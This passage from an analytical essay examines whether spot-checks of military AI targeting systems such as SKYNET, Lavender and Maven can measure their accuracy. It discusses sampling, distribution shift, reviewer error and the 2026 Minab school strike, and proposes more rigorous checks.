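| Random forest trained on the known couriers | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| The same, with extra phones from intelligence reports | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which sorts phones by a series of simple questions. The analysts found the extra phones by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the numbers with interesting travel patterns.

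Even small false alarm rates produce many false positives when applied to 55 million phones. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculates that a rate of 0.18 percent would mean about 99,000. The improved rate of 0.008 percent would mean 4,400. At that rate, if Pakistan had 100 such couriers and the classifier found half of them, about 1 percent of the flagged phones would belong to couriers.

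The improved rate is uncertain because 0.008 percent of 100,000 test phones is only eight phones. With so few, the true number of false alarms across all 55 million phones could plausibly be anywhere from about 2,200 to 8,700. The miss rate is much more uncertain. If the classifier found four of the seven couriers, the 95 percent interval for its recall, the share of couriers it finds, would run from 25 to 84 percent. The millions of other phones don't narrow that interval, because recall is measured only on couriers. The seven were also the couriers the agency had managed to identify, not a random sample of all couriers.

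Patrick Ball, the research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticised the test in Ars Technica in 2016. He said there were too few known terrorists to train and test a model, and that the assessment was worthless if the NSA had used the same records for both. The first criticism is right. The second does not apply to the courier phones, because the analysts left each one out of the training data before testing on it. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) was therefore too sweeping when it reported that the NSA did not appear to have tested the system with new data. The slides do not show whether the analysts also used separate sets of ordinary phones for training and testing. If they used the same ones, the classifier had already been trained to treat those phones as harmless, and the real false alarm rate would be higher than 0.18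 percent.

Ball was more measured in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*, where he said that random forests were a good algorithm but that the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative. Jim Treinen, a researcher at the security company ProtectWise, agreed in the same article that so few examples could make the results look too good. But he expected, or at least hoped, that the NSA used the output as advice and left the final decisions to human analysts.

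The slides give that defence some support. The analysts called their results preliminary and said much remained to be done. They looked closely at the 500 highest-scoring phones rather than every phone above the threshold, and the agency was already monitoring 21 of them. A random 500 would have included fewer than one on average. The scores were therefore very useful for choosing which phones to look at next, but this doesn't show that the 21 belonged to couriers, because the agency could have been monitoring a phone for some other reason or by mistake. Among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, who according to the slide worked for Al Jazeera. The slide also gave a watchlist number for him, so the agency already regarded him with suspicion. But a journalist who travels to meet militants may well move around much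 as a courier does.

Nobody has shown that the NSA used the classifier to choose people for drone strikes. Popular Science points out that the slides were several years old and that nobody outside the agency knew whether it had since refined or dropped the method.

For the narrower question it addressed, the Lavender check had a much better sample than SKYNET's seven couriers. If its two assumptions hold, several hundred files are enough to show that roughly nine names in ten were right and to rule out an accuracy of only 70 or 80 percent. They are too few to measure accuracy within small groups or the rate of rare errors. If either assumption fails, the estimate could be wrong even with a sample of 3,460 files and a margin of error of plus or minus one percentage point.

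## Whether the checked targets resemble the targets later struck

A random sample describes the list staff drew it from, at the threshold in force that day. The Israeli army reportedly checked Lavender about two weeks into the war and relied on the result for weeks afterwards. The 90 percent figure applies to those weeks only if the people the army struck then resembled the people whose files staff had checked. Statisticians call this resemblance representativeness, and drawing a bigger sample from the same list does not improve it.

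### Lower thresholds on slow days

The senior officer B. told Abraham that on days without enough high-scoring targets, officers attacked people with lower scores. If staff drew their sample only from people who met the usual threshold, it contained none of these lower-scoring people.

In a hypothetical case, a system marks 20,000 people at its usual threshold, and 90 percent of them are militants. A lower threshold adds 17,000 people, of whom 70 percent are militants. The longer list has 18,000 + 11,900 = 29,900 militants among 37,000 people, a precision of about 81 percent. The list has not quite doubled, but the number of people on it by mistake has risen from 2,000 to 7,100. A commander who still relied on the 90 percent figure would expect 3,700 mistakes.

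The damage depends on how good the system is in the lower band:

| Precision among the 17,000 people added | Wrong names on the longer list | Precision of the longer list |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 4,550 | 87.7% |
| 70% | 7,100 | 80.8% |
| 50% | 10,500 | 71.6% |

Even 81 percent overstates the accuracy of strikes on a slow day. Officers have run out of high-scoring targets, so they strike only people in the lower band, about three in ten of whom are the wrong people.

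The 90 percent figure could also be too low. If staff drew their sample when the army's threshold was loosest, precision was probably above 90 percent whenever the threshold was stricter. Abraham doesn't give the threshold at the time of the check, so it is unclear whether to adjust the figure up or down.

B. said the army also broadened its definition of a Hamas operative at times, and the machine then flagged civil defence workers and police officers, who he thought posed no danger to soldiers. A check made under the narrower definition does not measure the error rate under the broader one.

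The army's tracking list grew as well. Several programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when a marked person arrived home. Abraham's sources said that in the first two weeks they loaded several thousand people into these programs, including Hamas's elite Nukhba force, its anti-tank fighters and anyone who had entered Israel on October 7. Some weeks later the programs covered everyone Lavender had marked, tens of thousands of people. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 targets on his own initiative because the number of strikes had fallen. If the check included many fighters from the early list, about whom the army probably knew more, it would have overstated how accurately Lavender identified the junior suspects added later.

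### New terrain and new sensors

In December 2021 a US Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described an experimental program for recognising missiles. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well at first, with data from a sensor viewing one surface-to-surface missile from the side and above. When the testers gave it data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said.

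The 90 percent figure was the confidence that the program assigned to its own answers. Simpson gave no measured accuracy for the original conditions, so the figures don't show that accuracy fell from 90 percent to 25. Anyone who watched only the program's confidence would have seen nothing wrong, which makes the case a better warning. Lavender's scores from 1 to 100 could likewise stay high after the data behind them had changed.

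The evidence is thin because it is one general's recollection and doesn't include the number of trials. The viewing angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so the result doesn't show which change caused the failure. Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, calls such systems brittle and says the problem arises when too much of the training data comes from one vantage point. An air force can't easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every side, whereas developers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians.

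Accounts of Project Maven put its accuracy at around 30 percent in bad conditions but disagree about what those conditions were. *NYT* (York, 2024), a Kyiv Independent article, cites Bloomberg as reporting that accuracy fell from about 60 percent to 30 percent in snow. The Independent's *We want to use it for everything* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that it fell below 30 percent in desert terrain such as western Iraq, where the weather can abruptly change a landscape. Snow seems more likely, because *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* says that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that its success rate dropped elsewhere. Katrina Manson, who wrote the Bloomberg report, has also since described models that worked in the desert and failed in snow. Both versions could still be true, because a sandstorm can make a desert look unlike the training data.

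Manson later reported two more cases. According to *Point, click, destroy*, the models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores in Ukraine fell to between 10 and 30 percent. The models could not recognise objects in snow or pick out tanks that had lost their turrets, so they could not be used to assess battle damage.

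These failures are now several years old, and retraining partly fixed the one in Ukraine. The Americans collected new satellite images, including some of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had the companies retrain their models. The models' scores then began to recover, although Manson gives no final figure. The recovery took time, which an army may not have in the opening days of a war.

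Manson's account of the Pacific is more recent. In 2023 the US military began collecting images of Chinese vessels on a large scale. By the summer of 2025 it could show the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer. But in 2026 Manson said that accuracy at sea was still lower than anyone would want. On a boat with only one camera, a drop of spray on the lens could interfere with tracking.

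### Complete tests and representative tests

Testing a system on a thousand desert images doesn't show how well it works in snow, so a test has to cover every kind of condition the system will meet. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a paper about trains and cars, Wiesbrock (2026) argues that this is necessary but not enough. Wiesbrock wants test cases to be complete, covering every kind of situation in the system's operational design domain (the conditions in which it is supposed to work), and also representative, containing each kind about as often as it occurs there.

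The paper's example is a program that correctly recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. One tester shows it 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94 percent. Another shows it 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86 percent. Both testers count correctly, but the program will be used in Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, so it will be right about 90.7 percent of the time.

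To build a representative test for something more complicated, Wiesbrock proposes these steps:

1. Divide the domain into classes of situation, such as "black dog" or "sharp curve on a regional railway line".
2. Estimate how often each class occurs. If three in seven pictures show a dog and a third of dogs are black, one picture in seven shows a black dog.
3. Keep dividing until the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within a class.
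4. Draw test cases at random according to these frequencies.

The same model supplies a rule for when to stop testing. Suppose the system may fail in no more than a share p₀ of cases. Testers choose a margin of error d and need at least this many cases, where p̂ is the share of failures they observe and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence:

n ≥ (z / d)² × p̂

The system passes if the observed error rate, p̂, is below the limit minus the margin, p₀ − d. With a limit of 10 percent and a margin of three points, the observed rate must be below 7 percent. A system with 6 percent errors would therefore pass, provided testers checked about 257 cases, but one with 10 percent errors, as in the Lavender check, would not. The sample-size formula is an approximation for rare failures, so at these rates it gives a slightly larger sample than necessary.

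A second formula limits two risks, that of failing a good system and that of passing a bad one, much as acceptance sampling does. Here p is the failure rate that testers expect of a good system, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the two risks:

n ≥ [z₁ × √(p(1 − p)) + z₂ × √(p₀(1 − p₀))]² / (p₀ − p)²

Testers need 291 cases to distinguish an error rate of 5 percent from one of 10 percent, with a 5 percent risk of mistaking either rate for the other. A check of several hundred targets can include that many, but testers have to draw the cases at random from the conditions in which the army will use the system. If those conditions change, the original 291 cases no longer show that the system passes.

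Old results can still be useful, because testers can give them new weights. The earlier example of a stratified sample found a precision of 96 percent among people with high scores, 86 percent in the middle and 66 percent just above the threshold, which came to 90 percent for the whole list. Suppose the next month's strikes come 20 percent from the top band, 30 percent from the middle and 50 percent from the bottom:

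0.2 × 96% + 0.3 × 86% + 0.5 × 66% = 78%

Staff could calculate this before the month began, without opening another file. Wiesbrock cautions that reweighting also changes the statistical certainty of a result. In this example the margin of error grows from 3.2 points to 5.1, because half the estimate now comes from the 100 files in the bottom band. Reweighting also needs some results from every class, so it can't produce a figure for snow from a test without snow, or for people who scored below the old threshold.

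Nobody in an army knows how often each condition will occur in next month's war. Wiesbrock replies that any approximation is better than none, and reports that in a simple experiment even rough frequencies worked much better than choosing test cases by combining features. That is good advice for a railway, where no opponent controls how often it snows, but it applies less well to war because the enemy has some control over the frequencies.

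### Phones, camouflage and updates

Many Gazans changed the army's data without trying to deceive anyone. Phones kept changing hands, and one of Abraham's sources said no automatic method could determine with complete confidence who a number belonged to. The fighting later destroyed or damaged most homes and displaced almost the whole population, which made it harder for the army to rely on its databases and home-tracking software. A model that classified a man correctly in October could therefore misclassify whoever had his phone in December.

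A spot-check may entirely miss an enemy's deliberate adaptation. Suppose a detector finds 60 of 100 tanks and marks six rocks as tanks, for a precision of 91 percent. If the enemy covers half the tanks with nets, the detector might find 30 tanks and mark three rocks in a smaller search area. Its precision would still be 91 percent, although it would now miss 70 tanks instead of 40. Decoys, by contrast, lower precision by adding false detections. A Ukrainian weapon maker quoted by Air Force Times in March 2026 said that autonomous targeting works in "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged", which suggests that camouflage still helps against it.

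An enemy can also attack the software. *US Air Force grapples with vexing problem of AI spoofing* (Reim, 2020) reported that the Pentagon feared adversaries could make a system detect targets that did not exist or miss real ones. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) recommends that Air Force testers attack the AI component themselves. A random sample from a quiet week would contain no such attacks, so its error rate would not show how the system performs under attack.

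Precision can fall even if nobody hides and the software stays the same. In the earlier example, a list of 2,000 people contained 1,800 militants and 200 civilians. Suppose ground fighting kills half the militants on the list, and staff remove their names. The list would then have 900 militants and the same 200 civilians, so its precision would fall from 90 to 82 percent.

The software does change, sometimes very fast. Manson told Bateman that in the early days of the war in Ukraine, the Americans had companies retrain the models overnight. *Point, click, destroy* reports that the military cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use there in 2021 and 2022. The Maven Smart System has since gained data feeds and language models. A retrained model may be much better than the old one, in which case the old figure understates its accuracy. Critics who quote Maven's 30 percent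 today make the mistake of relying on an old result, as does an officer who quotes a good result from before the snow.

### From a correct name to a correct strike

The US Air Force divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, according to Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*. A spot-check of names covers part of the first step. An army can correctly identify a man as a member of Hamas and still follow the wrong phone, bomb the wrong house, or bomb the right house at the wrong time.

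One of Abraham's sources described a strike of the last kind. The army learned that a target was at home at eight in the evening, and the air force bombed the building at three in the morning. By then the man had moved to another house with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. Lavender could have identified the man correctly, in which case a check of its names would have counted him as a success.

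Suppose the army is right about the person 90 percent of the time and about the place 90 percent of the time. If an error in one makes an error in the other neither more nor less likely, the army is right about both 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). With three such steps, it gets all of them right 73 percent of the time, and with six, 53 percent.

Real steps need not be independent. In general:

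Probability that both are right = probability that the person is right × probability that the place is right when the person is right

If each of two steps is 90 percent accurate, between 80 and 90 percent of targets will be right at both. The figure is 90 percent if the errors always fall on the same targets, and 80 percent if they never do. A common cause can make the errors coincide. If a civilian uses a phone that once belonged to a militant, the phone can put him on the list and then lead the army to his home.

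The tracking step can also make the strikes less accurate than the list. Abraham's sources said that some targets were at home in the evening and then slept elsewhere, for instance underground. A civilian who does not know he is on a list has less reason to hide. In an invented example, a list contains 900 militants and 100 civilians, and the tracking software catches half the militants at home but 90 percent of the civilians. The army would then strike 450 militants and 90 civilians, so militants would make up 90 percent of the list but only 83 percent of the people struck. A check of the people actually struck could detect such an effect, but a check of the list could not, whatever its size.

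According to Abraham's sources, software estimated the number of bystanders in a separate step. It took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of residents thought to have left the neighbourhood. If half had left, it counted five people in a house where ten had lived. The army did not watch the houses to check who was there. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

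American systems also have weak points outside the recognition step. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites LA Times findings that database failures led to the strike on the school in Minab. Perfect detection of buildings would not have corrected the database. In the DASH-2 exercise, AI tools produced ten attack plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* notes that some of the AI's plans would not have worked.

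### Checking again during use

Someone who trusts spot-checks can answer most of these objections by proposing to repeat the checks. An army doesn't have to rely on one result from the second week of a war. If each file takes an hour, ten analysts could check 100 new targets in one ten-hour day each week.

A weekly sample of 100 usually detects a large fall in precision. Suppose the army investigates whenever it finds 16 or more errors in the sample. If precision is still 90 percent, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 4 percent of weeks. If precision has dropped to 80 percent, the probability of an investigation in the first week is about 87 percent.

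A smaller or more local fall in precision is harder to catch. If a tenth of the week's strikes come from a low band with a precision of 70 percent, overall precision falls only to 88 percent, and the alarm goes off about one week in seven. Staff therefore need separate samples for each score band, and preferably for each kind of terrain. Wiesbrock makes the same argument using the example of a system that misses one light-skinned person in ten billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million. On average it meets a limit of about one in 100 million, but its miss rate for dark-skinned people is about twice that limit. Requiring the system to pass separately for each group solves this problem but takes many more test cases.

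The checks also have to be frequent enough for the pace of the war. According to the Arms Control Association, the US military struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in the first 38 days. That is about 2,400 a week. A unit that retested only every 90 days, as the 18th Airborne Corps did in 2024, could have relied on an old result for that whole period. Even a weekly check finds a fault only after some of the strikes have taken place, so when the army itself makes a change, such as lowering a threshold, it needs to check a new sample before anyone acts on the longer list of targets.

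An army that had done all this could prove it from its records:

| What an investigator would want to know | Record that would show it |
|---|---|
| Whether staff kept checking | The date of each sample and the list from which they drew it |
| Whether the system changed between checks | A dated log of thresholds, definitions, model versions and data feeds |
| Whether some groups did worse | Files checked and errors found, by score band, period and terrain |
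| Which step went wrong | Separate verdicts on the person, the phone, the house and the hour |
| Whether anyone acted on a bad result | Orders to raise the threshold, retrain the model or pause strikes |

The fourth of these records probably does not exist for Lavender's junior targets, because the army reportedly dropped its post-strike checks on them. Officers received only a report on whether the air force had bombed the building.

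US Central Command may not record which strikes used AI, in which case it has no list from which to draw a sample. A senior US official said that AI had helped identify targets for airstrikes in Iraq in February 2024. But when The Independent and the monitoring group Airwars investigated the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed in those strikes, Central Command said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved.

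## Whether reviewers of classified files can tell a right answer from a wrong one

An officer checking whether Lavender was right about a man can read what the army has collected on him, such as phone records and informants' reports, and decide whether it shows that the man belongs to Hamas. The check treats the officer's verdict as the correct answer, although he cannot look up whether the man is a member and may never find out.

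A spot-check therefore measures how often reviewers agree with the machine. The result equals the system's precision only if the reviewers make no mistakes or their mistakes cancel out. Otherwise it is too high or too low, however large the sample.

### Tanks, buildings and members of a group

Reviewers who doubt that a yellow box contains a tank can ask for a sharper image or one from another angle, and soldiers who later take the ground can walk up to the object. This evidence comes from outside the image that the model labeled, so it can expose the model's mistake.

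Membership of an armed group leaves only indirect traces. Human Rights Watch describes a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who headed Unit 8200, about a "target machine" very similar to Lavender. Sariel's possible grounds for suspicion include social connections, sharing a chat group with a suspected militant, and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. A family that has fled three bombed neighbourhoods has also changed address repeatedly. If the machine flags the father partly for that reason, a reviewer who sees the addresses in his file may take them as support for the machine's answer, and rereading the file would not help.

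Better evidence sometimes turns up later. Soldiers may capture a membership list, or an armed group may publicly mourn a man as one of its fighters. But such evidence covers only some of the people in a sample, and it is more likely to prove that someone was a militant than that he was not.

Buildings fall somewhere in between. A satellite can photograph the outside of a building, but its use can change without the army updating its record.

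### How the definition decides the score

One of Abraham's sources thought the boundary of Hamas membership was vague. He asked how close to Hamas a person has to be before a machine should count that person as a member. He wondered about someone who takes no salary from Hamas but helps it in all sorts of ways, and about someone who used to belong.

Another source, who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and other employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in the training data. He did not consider these people militants. He thought that training on them made Lavender more likely to pick out civilians by mistake when the army ran it on the general population, because the system had learned to look for a civilian pattern of communication.

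Suppose reviewers read 300 files without error and find 225 fighters from the military wing, 45 police officers, civil defence workers and ministry employees, and 30 people with no tie to Hamas. They will report 90 percent accuracy if they count everyone on the Hamas government's payroll as an operative, and 75 percent if they count only fighters. On a list of 37,000 names, that difference is 5,550 people.

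The 45 payroll cases are mistakes the machine learned from its training data. Reviewers who use the definition behind that data will count them as correct, so the check cannot detect the problem. A looser definition even improves the score. If the army broadens the definition during a war, as the senior officer B. said it sometimes did, and then runs a new check under the broader definition, the result may stay at 90 percent while the number of civilians on the list grows.

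Abraham's article does not make clear which definition the reviewers applied. An army could avoid this ambiguity by having its lawyers write the definition before the check and state whether it covers the police officer, the rescue worker and the man who left Hamas years ago. Reviewers would still disagree about some files, but they would all be applying the same definition.

### Reading secret files

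Very little is publicly known about the conditions in which staff checked Lavender, except for signs that the reviewers were insiders. Human Rights Watch had no access to the system and could not determine which data raise a person's score. The discussion below is inferred from how intelligence organisations usually handle secrets, and the army may have done better in this case.

Few people can review these files. A reviewer needs a security clearance and specific permission to see them, and probably has to understand intercepted Arabic. Most of the people who qualify will work for the unit that built the system or wants to use it. Even an honest reviewer may resolve a doubtful case in the system's favour if their commander is demanding more targets.

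Even a reviewer with security clearance may see only a summary. Agencies hide the names of informants and the methods used to intercept calls, so a file might include a source's claim that a man belongs to a militant group but omit who the source is and how they knew. The reviewer then cannot tell whether the claim came from another militant or from a neighbour with a grudge.

The machine and the reviewer probably also rely on much of the same data. If the army's records still link a phone to a militant who gave it away, both will attribute the militant's contacts to the new owner. Shared errors like this can make a careful reviewer nearly useless. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 civilians have ordinary files and ten are using militants' old phones. A reviewer who saw all 1,000 files might correctly reject the 990 and wrongly confirm the ten, which would make him right 99 percent of the time. But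 if the machine flags only the ten, they are the only civilians he will see in the spot-check, and he will get them all wrong.

Finally, reviewers cannot ask the suspect whether the system is right about him. A bank can phone a customer about a payment its software flagged as fraud, but an army that phoned a suspected militant would warn him. He cannot complain about being on a list he does not know exists, so a mistake that one conversation might clear up stays in the file.

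### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978, and it works for spot-checks too. Let p be the true precision, q the share of the sample that reviewers confirm, a the share of right names that they confirm, and r the share of wrong names that they reject. The confirmed files consist of right names that reviewers recognised and wrong names that they let through:

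q = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − r)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q + r − 1) / (a + r − 1)

Suppose reviewers confirm 98 percent of right names but reject only 30 percent of wrong ones, and they confirm 90 percent of all the names they check. The true precision is then (0.9 + 0.3 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.3 − 1), or about 71 percent. For example, in a sample of 700 files with 500 right names and 200 wrong ones, these reviewers would confirm 490 of the right names and 140 of the wrong ones, for a total of 630, or 90 percent.

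The next table keeps the 98 percent and the result of 90 percent, and varies how many wrong names the reviewers reject.

| Wrong names that reviewers reject | True precision | Wrong names on a list of 37,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91.8% | about 3,020 |
| 90% | 90.9% | about 3,360 |
| 60% | 86.2% | about 5,100 |
| 30% | 71.4% | about 10,570 |
| 20% | 55.6% | about 16,440 |
| 10% | 0% | 37,000 |

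The last row is correct, because reviewers who reject only one in ten wrong names would confirm 90 percent of a list with no militants on it.

Reviewers can also be too strict. If they confirmed only 92 percent of right names and rejected 95 percent of wrong ones, a result of 90 percent would mean a true precision of nearly 98 percent. Reviewer error alone therefore does not imply that Lavender did worse than reported. But the conditions described above mostly encourage reviewers to confirm names, so an overestimate is more likely.

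The correction also widens the margin of sampling error by dividing it by a + r − 1. With 270 of 300 names confirmed, the uncorrected 95 percent interval runs from 86 to 93 percent. For reviewers who reject 30 percent of wrong names, the corrected interval runs from about 57 to 82 percent. If reviewers confirm right and wrong names at the same rate, the divisor is zero and the check provides no information about the list.

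Nobody outside the Israeli army can apply the formula to Lavender, because a and r are unknown. The army may not know them either. To measure r, the army would need a set of people whom the machine had wrongly flagged and whose innocence it had established some other way, but it reportedly stopped investigating strikes on junior targets. A single value of r would also hide large differences between kinds of mistake. The figures of 30 and 60 percent are only illustrations.

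### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and its grounds. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), though other death tolls differ somewhat. The strike is the best-documented recent case of a military checking a target against a record that was wrong, although it was not a failure of a spot-check.

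The school once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis which found that a wall between the school and the compound first appeared in satellite images between 2013 and 2016. The school operated openly, and a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

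The official US targeting database still listed the site of the Iran school strike as a Guard Corps naval facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that the tool was not connected to the database and that the analyst's remarks never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody corrected the entry. The New York Times found that targeting officials were using imagery seven years out of date.

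The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and staff often have to enter information by hand. Its replacement is years behind schedule. Old entries had caused trouble before. Some targeting data on Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, staff needed more than a year to update the critical information on targets there.

Before the war with Iran, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which left planners less time to finalise targets. Staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System still under its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Target-list work that had once taken hours took several minutes.

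Several later checks might have caught the mistake. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that people would have reviewed the targets in the last day or two before the attack. If something had seemed odd, they would normally have asked for a computer vision comparison of old and new images. The military experts he consulted did not know whether anyone had requested one. But reviewers who saw only outdated information had little reason to be suspicious.

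US doctrine also describes an optional step called target vetting, in which officials assess the intelligence behind a target, including any new imagery and any disagreement about what the target is. A former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" for a commander to skip this step for the first day of a campaign. Central Command vetted targets before the war, but The Decoder says it is unclear whether the command used this optional process.

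Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian harm teams reviewed the site. Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the command had also decided not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. It is uncertain whether one would have raised questions about the school.

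### People's data and the software's part

In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists and said AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation agreed that the intelligence was outdated but said that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in the Maven Smart System. Some had expected it to flag old or inconsistent information, though the Los Angeles Times could not establish why.

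Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The accounts are compatible. People created the database entry and failed to correct it, and nothing published so far suggests that an algorithm mistook the school for a naval base. But some staff seem to have trusted the software to check the data, which Palantir says is not its responsibility.

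The September sources deserve more weight on this point because they took part in the investigation, although they were anonymous and could share only some of what they knew. Albergotti is probably right that software could have spotted the new walls or found the school online, but someone would have had to set it to do so.

### What investigators have established

An initial military review had found by early March that the US was probably responsible. Central Command officers had created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a New York Times report cited by Human Rights Watch. Admiral Cooper then ordered a fuller investigation, led by an Air Force general from outside his command, who submitted it in April. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that a related review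 of the intelligence had been delayed.

By mid-October the Pentagon had not published the findings. Officials planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, though they had not made a final decision. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. Most of what the public knows about the findings therefore comes from anonymous officials.

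A UN fact-finding mission published its own conclusions on September 17. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the US carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission found no sign of military use of the school. It said the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target went beyond negligence, because the US knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building.

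The mission also said the US had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This is hard to reconcile with the officials' account that the site was on the list as a naval facility. Both could be true if planners had a report about a commander as well as the old database entry. The Pentagon's report might clear this up.

The Minab strike is not enough to establish an error rate for Maven or for US targeting. It is one terrible case among more than 1,000 targets, and even the number of known mistakes that day is disputed. The UN mission also blames the US for hitting a sports centre in Lamerd, but Central Command says it launched no strikes into that city.

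The case does show how a check can fail. Suppose staff take 1,000 targets from a database, 50 of them from out-of-date entries, and reviewers compare each target with its entry. All 1,000 will match, so the reviewers will report 100 percent accuracy when the true figure is 95 percent. Adding reviewers won't change the result. Checking the no-strike list may not help either, because US doctrine describes MIDB as the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists. A building that it wrongly lists as a naval facility may therefore be missing from the list of protected sites.

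Israeli data may have a similar weakness. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be operational data in the source code of the Israeli army's evacuation website. The population figures for Gaza were consistent with a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the army used them. If analysts relied on them to estimate the number of bystanders, a reviewer who checked an estimate against the same figures would have confirmed it, even if the neighbourhood had changed greatly since the census.

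### A better check

Reviewers should not know whether the system flagged a person, because automation bias may lead them to agree with it. Hiding the score is not enough if every file they review belongs to someone the system flagged, because they can guess the result. Staff also need to mix in files of people it did not flag.

Staff can also use these extra files to test the reviewers. Suppose they add 300 unflagged men at random from a population in which few men are militants. If reviewers confirm 60 of them as militants, they are wrongly confirming nearly one civilian in five, so r is about 80 percent. r is probably lower for the flagged list, because the civilians' files there look more like militants' files.

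Two reviewers should judge each file separately. Staff can then measure how often they agree, but the raw percentage is misleading when most answers are "yes". If each reviewer confirms 270 of 300 files, they will agree on 82 percent by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

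Suppose the two reviewers agree on 256 of the 300 files, or 85 percent. They both confirm 248 and both reject eight, and each rejects 22 that the other confirms. Kappa is about 0.19, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Either reviewer alone would have reported that 90 percent of the names were right. But they disagree about 44 of the 52 files that at least one of them rejected, so the army doesn't know which names are wrong.

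High agreement between reviewers would be more reassuring, but both could still be wrong for the same reason. Analysts reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting the wrong entry.

Staff can test reviewers by planting files of people whose status the army already knows from other evidence. Suppose they include 50 known civilians who resemble the people the machine flags, and reviewers reject 30. The estimate of r is then 60 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 46 to 72 percent. If reviewers confirm 98 percent of right names and 90 percent of the main sample, the true precision is probably between 82 and 89 percent, before allowing for chance in the main sample. That range is wide, but much better than having no estimate of r. The hard part is finding 50 suitable civilians, because obvious ones, such as well-known doctors, would make the test too easy.

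Reviewers also need a third verdict, "undetermined", for files that do not contain enough evidence. Suppose they confirm 216 of 300 people as militants, reject 24 and cannot decide about 60. Without the undecided cases, accuracy is 216 out of 240, or 90 percent. But the share of right names in the whole sample could be from 72 percent, if all 60 are civilians, to 92 percent, if all 60 are militants. Since the laws of war presume that a person is a civilian, an army deciding whom to attack should count the undecided cases as wrong names and use the 72 percent. Abraham doesn't say what Lavender's reviewers did with files that had too little evidence.

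Reviewers' checks would improve most if they had sources that the system did not use. For a system that relies on phone data, reviewers might use captured membership lists or interviews with detainees. For a building, they could use a new satellite image or a public map. Reuters, for example, found the Minab school in Iranian business listings.

### What secrecy permits

Secrecy is a weaker excuse for a poor check than it may seem. The answers in this table are judgements about what an army could do without revealing anything, not a record of what any army does.

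| Feature | Possible in secret? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the machine's answer | Yes | Staff must prepare unflagged files too |
| A second reviewer | Yes | It doubles the reviewing time |
| Reviewers from another unit | Yes | They need access to the files |
| An "undetermined" verdict | Yes | The reported precision may fall |
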